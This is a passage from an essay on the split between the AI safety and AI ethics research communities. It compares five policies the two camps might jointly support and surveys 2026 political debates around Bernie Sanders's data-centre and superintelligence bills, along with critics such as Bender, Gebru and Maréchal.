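The argument works well for surveillance, disinformation and military AI, but not for a program that unfairly rejects job applicants, which is unjust even if it adds nothing to the risk of extinction. Anyone who opposed such programs only to prevent a larger catastrophe would have reason to stop opposing them if they found a more effective way to prevent it, so ethics critics can't rely on this argument to protect everything they care about.

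### How separate are the two research communities?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observed that researchers on the harms of current AI rarely, if ever, discussed existential threats. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller later measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between them.

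This study mainly measured co-authorship, so the two groups may read and cite each other more than it suggests. Some separation is also normal, since researchers in any speciality mostly work with others in it. But so few papers connect the two groups that a handful of people changing jobs could cut many of the ties between them.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the communities focused on present harms and extinction risk could cooperate on policy without first settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, one councillor might vote for a speed limit to protect children and another to reduce noise. Whether the two AI communities could agree in this way depends on the rule being proposed.

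### Five policies

| Policy | Present harms | Extinction risk | Support among AI ethics researchers and critics | Support among people who fear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Helps, if auditors look for bias and errors | Helps, if auditors look for dangerous abilities | Deborah Raji | Signers of the pause letter, Amodei |
| Liability | Compensates victims and deters carelessness | Deters smaller disasters | Gebru | Signers of the pause letter |
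| Incident reporting | Reveals patterns that no single victim can see | Gives early warning | Algorithmic Justice League | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Limits on data centres | Reduces local pollution and demand for power | Slows the growth of computing power, unless builders go abroad | Bender and Hanna | Bernie Sanders |
| Halt to training larger models | Mostly leaves existing products in use | Delays more dangerous models | Little | Sanders, Nate Soares |

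Raji, who attended the Senate's closed forum in 2023, has long argued for giving independent auditors legal access to AI systems. But auditors find only the problems they test for, so testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon won't show whether an employer's software rejects too many women.

Since 2023 New York City has required employers to commission bias audits of some hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether it covers them. A law on frontier models wouldn't fix that, so a joint campaign would have to ask for both bias audits and frontier model audits, and for the staff to enforce them.

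**Liability.** Some AI disasters would cost more than any company could pay. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. The person harmed in the small accident would also have a stronger case, so this is one of the easier policies for both camps to support.

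Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League has studied how people could report harm from algorithms, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, called in 2024 for a national AI incident reporting system. The two groups would still have to agree on what should be reported. California's SB 53 requires reports when, for example, a developer loses control of a frontier model and someone is injured, but not when a program wrongly cuts off a person's benefits. One office could collect both kinds of report, provided that reports of dramatic incidents didn't take up all its staff's time.

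**Limits on data centres.** In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national ban on building data centres. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, the ban would last until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. The newsletter's editor, Shakeel Hashim, who takes extinction risk seriously, complained that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective". The bill included broad export controls to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, but Hashim considered them only a stopgap unless there was also an international treaty.

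Stopping a proposed data centre would immediately benefit the people who live near it. The effect on extinction risk is less certain, because labs could go on training models in existing data centres, and programmers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

**A halt to training larger models.** Sanders introduced a second bill, with Representative Greg Casar, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *'Global Financial Crisis?* describes the ban as permanent, while Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) reports that Sanders wants these restrictions to last until a federal body can guarantee safety. Sanders defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the second part of the definition, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a system outperforms people, but they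 would still need a way to test whether it could destroy or disempower humanity.

Soares wants an international ban on research towards superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, he argues that nobody would get a second attempt to control it. Ethics critics have less reason to support this ban. It would reduce the electricity companies use for training, but employers, police forces and armies could keep using the models they have.

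### The left in 2026

Well before the September warnings, Sanders (2025) combined the two concerns in *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* He asked whether a handful of billionaires should shape the future without democratic control. He cited his staff's estimate that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and he feared that a superintelligent AI might take control of the planet.

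In April 2026 Sanders held a public discussion of existential risk with two researchers from North America and two from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark put the risk of civilisation collapsing at probably well over 20 per cent and also talked about meeting Megan Garcia, the mother whose lawsuit against Character.AI a Florida judge had allowed to proceed. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, said that present systems are already dangerous because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Bender has made a similar point for years.

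Bender was appalled by the event all the same. The following week, Bender and Hanna (2026) recorded a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, in which they played clips of the event and mocked them together with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned labour and data centres only in passing. Maréchal had admired a press conference he gave with union leaders a few weeks earlier, and couldn't find out what had changed his mind about superintelligence.

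MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports Gebru's view that politicians act on company press releases instead of asking expert mathematicians what the results mean. She says the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that this haste produces badly written laws.

Hashim's criticism of the data centre bill supports Gebru's point about the drafting. Representative Yassamin Ansari provides an example of the haste. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. Nobody had verified the proof by the following Sunday, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that superintelligence was arriving and Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Gebru's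 account is less fair to Sanders, who had investigated AI for months and consulted Hinton before his 2025 article.

Sanders and Gebru also agree more than their dispute suggests. In an October column for *The Atlantic*, summarised by Інше ТВ, Sanders blamed the plans of Altman, Musk and Thiel on transhumanism, much as Gebru and Torres had. He quoted Altman's 2017 remark that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. Gebru and Torres think this ideology led its believers to imagine a danger, but Sanders thinks the believers are creating a real one.

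Journalists on the left were divided too. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, cautioned left-leaning critics against dismissing Coxon by reflex, though he had voiced similar suspicions himself. He drew a more modest lesson from the warnings, that companies are rapidly building systems that often do things their makers didn't intend. He also passed on the mathematician Terence Tao's concern that AI is making mathematicians less willing to collaborate and share information, a present harm that neither camp usually lists.

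Zeteo treated the matter as a debate with two sides. On 15 September it published an essay by Soares arguing that the threat of extinction was real and urgent, and the next day it published one by Paris Marx. Marx, who thinks the warnings help to sell AI, saw a greater threat in the environmental damage AI companies do. Zeteo did not publish a third essay arguing that both men had a point.

The public may be less divided than the writers. Sanders cited figures showing that 74 per cent of Americans distrust the heads of AI companies and 73 per cent fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If both figures come from the same survey, at least 47 per cent of respondents hold both opinions.

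### The case against an alliance

Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, attack the "untenable middle ground" of people who admit that AI does harm but defend "responsible" use of it. The phrase does not refer to people who want ethics and safety researchers to cooperate. But when announcing the essay, Bender (2026) called for "firm 'AI' resistance", and that stance still affects an alliance between the two groups, because audits and safety tests rest on the assumption that some version of these products is acceptable.

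Bender and Muldowney, a journalist who works with her, argue that people end up defending the companies because they accept the label "AI". For example, a historian who relies on software that turns scanned pages into text may feel obliged to say that AI is not all bad. Once the historian treats that software as a separate tool, he or she no longer needs to defend chatbots. Bender and Muldowney also reject the reply that critics who fly or eat meat are hypocrites, since by that standard nobody could object to anything.

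Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026) had argued against refusal seven months earlier. It compares refusing AI to abstinence-only sex education, which has a poor record of preventing teenage pregnancy, and recommends that communities learn about AI and demand control over it. The record of sex education is weak evidence about whether refusing AI would work. A better objection is that many people can't refuse, since a job applicant has no say in how an employer sorts applications. Bender has an answer to this, because *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) calls for refusal and also for rules on data and labour that would bring the companies "to heel".

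Maréchal also objects that an alliance would concede that superintelligence is coming. She pointed out on the podcast that nuclear weapons exist, whereas superintelligence doesn't, and that nobody talks about bombs as if they made decisions. Like Gebru, she thinks that talk of runaway AI lets its makers escape responsibility. If Bender and Gebru campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, they would lend credibility to a claim they consider marketing.

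This is a good reason for them to avoid that campaign, but not every shared policy. A law that makes companies report accidents needn't mention superintelligence. In Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI*, Naomi Klein said that executives are racing towards AGI because they want to be free of their workers. A union can also fight that plan without deciding whether AGI is possible.

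Bender also rejected Sanders's comparison with nuclear treaties, because those covered governments' own weapons and an AI treaty would have to control private companies. But governments have agreed to restrict private companies before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of which private companies made.

Maréchal's last objection was that effective altruists were funding congressional campaigns, fellowships and think tanks. She accused progressives of assuming that the enemy of their enemy must be their friend. Bender and Hanna were still worried in November. According to the description of an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, leading Democrats responded to voters' rejection of data centres by moving closer to the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters".

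Safety advocates have the opposite fear, that campaigners on present harms will take over. Transformer calls safety advocates a "very junior partner" in the movement against AI and quotes the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to win any conflict because they have more supporters. When Ocasio-Cortez presented the data centre bill, she used the word "existential" about deepfakes, immigration raids and electricity costs, and did not discuss extinction.

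### What each side would have to give up

Safety advocates would have to spend money and political favours on problems that have little to do with extinction. Someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying within a decade would find it hard to spend a year working on electricity prices. Safety advocates would probably also have to keep more distance from the labs. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". A group that depends on a company for access to its models or jobs for its members can't easily support a lawsuit against it.

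Ethics critics would have to stop treating every extinction warning as a sales pitch and judge a proposed rule by its effects, even when they dislike the reasons for it. Gebru would be working with effective altruists, whose ideas she traces to eugenics. Whittaker would find cooperation easier, since she mainly objects to a few companies controlling the technology, and audits or incident reports would reduce that control. Bender would have the most to lose, because a company that passes an outside audit can advertise the result, and more people may then trust a product she wants them to refuse.
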